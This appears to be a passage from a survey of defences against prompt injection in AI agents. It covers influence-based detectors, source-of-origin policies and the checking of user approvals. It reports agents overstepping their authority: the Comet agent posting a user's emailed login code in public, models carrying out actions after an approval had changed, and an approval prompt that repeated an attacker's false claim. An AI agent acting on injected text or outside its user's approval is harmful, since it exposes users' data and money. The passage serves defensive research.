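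The results in the first three rows come from AgentDojo, but the groups used different attacks and versions of the benchmark, so the table can't be used to rank the designs. Each group also tested its own system, mostly against standard attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops known attacks but fails against new ones. Designs that use fixed rules for the final decision should be less vulnerable to new attacks than designs that rely on a model's judgment, provided the rules cover the right inputs.

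### Data that has to influence actions

One objection to all these systems is that an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so data from a tool determines where the money goes. But the tool has no authority to choose the recipient, because the user already chose Alice.

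Some defences look for attacks by estimating how much each passage influenced a tool call. They remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the model is to make the same call. If outside text supports the call more than the user's request does, they treat the call as suspicious. Ahad and colleagues tested this idea on 24 matched cases, each with two versions in which the action and the user's permission were identical. The user supplied a value, such as the account number, in one version, and a legitimate tool supplied the same value in the other.

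When the value came from a tool, the score shifted towards suspicious in all 24 cases, with both models used to calculate it. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. The score was still useful because unauthorised transfers scored as more suspicious overall, but no single threshold could separate them cleanly from legitimate ones.

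Complete defences based on influence had similar trouble. AttriGuard, which reruns the agent's decision with weakened outside text, blocked 47.1 percent of the authorised actions in the matched cases and 36.3 percent of the unauthorised ones. It did better in a live test with conflicting outside text, where it reduced the rate of the chosen unauthorised outcome from 24.3 to 2.9 percent. AgentWatcher cut attacks from 16 percent to zero, but completed tasks fell from 60 to 28 percent. These studies were small and the matched cases were artificial, but the results are still good evidence that a defence should not treat influence as proof of an attack.

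A system that checks origins can avoid this mistake if its policy specifies what each source may decide. In Alice's case, the bank's directory may supply her account number but may not replace her with someone else. A policy that required every input to be trusted would block the transfer, much as FIDES blocked some of the banking tasks.

Louck and colleagues discuss a harder example from AttriGuard's developers. A user tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language then determines the recipient, as the user intended. An attacker who controls the page can change its language to send the email to the wrong one of the two, but cannot add a third recipient unless the software allows it. The user's instruction permits two outcomes, so a good policy should allow both and nothing else.

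Sometimes an agent must follow a third party's procedure. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and asks for it on the next page. If Dana has asked the agent to sign in there, it should fetch the code from her mail and enter it. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent also fetched a code from the user's mail, but the user had asked only for a summary, and the agent posted the code in public. Software can distinguish the two cases by checking the user's request and the code's destination, but not by checking only whether outside text led the agent to open the mailbox.

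*Conflux* (2026) formally separates the record of everyone whose input influenced an action from the record of what the access rules permit. Whether the action may go ahead depends on both records. The software does not have to decide whether a passage was an attack. A recorded grant can give a party authority, but no more than the person who made the grant has.

This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to specify which decisions each source may influence. Developers can often do this in advance for payments and bookings. But if Dana tells the agent to "deal with my inbox", the planner would have to guess what she wants each sender to influence, and a wrong guess would either block her work or let a stranger direct it.

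### When asking the user helps

Asking Dana is a sensible fallback when the software cannot settle the question. Suppose Acme is a new supplier that isn't in the register. The only account number is in its email, so the policy blocks the payment. Dana may be able to find out whether the number is right, but the prompt has to give her enough information to start.

A good approval prompt would show Dana that the agent wants to pay 320 euros to a particular account, that the account number comes only from an outside email, and that the register has no entry for Acme. She could then call the supplier on a number she found elsewhere before approving. "Pay the Acme invoice?" is a poor prompt because she has already asked for that.

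The software should take these details from the actual call and its own origin labels. If the model writes the approval request, an attacker who has fooled the model can fool Dana too. This happened in Choi and colleagues' test of Claude Code, where the approval request repeated the attacker's false claim about who had recommended a piece of software.

Showing the source helps less with the false amount, because Dana would see that the 499 euros came from Acme's invoice, as she would expect. She would catch the error only if she remembered the price or the prompt also showed the purchase order for 320 euros.

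Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. The software should therefore ask rarely. With origin labels, it can let routine payments through and ask only when an important input comes from an unexpected source. Dana is more likely to read one question about a new account number than the thirtieth question about paying a regular supplier.

After Dana approves, the software still has to make sure that her approval covers what the agent does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Lena's approval of Oskar's comment had the second problem once he edited it overnight.

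Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval at the moment the action takes effect. At least one complete and current approval must cover that exact action, and parts of different approvals cannot be combined to make one. Suppose Dana approves payment for the first version of an invoice, then approves a corrected version, and later withdraws the second approval. A careless check might pass because she has a current approval and once approved the corrected version. But her current approval is for the first version, so the agent has no permission to pay the corrected one.

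Telling the model about this rule is not enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro put the rule in five models' prompts, then changed an approval or another relevant fact during the task. When told of the change in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. When the service that carries out the action made the check, it refused the unauthorised action regardless of the model's decision. The check added less than a millisecond on average in his tests.
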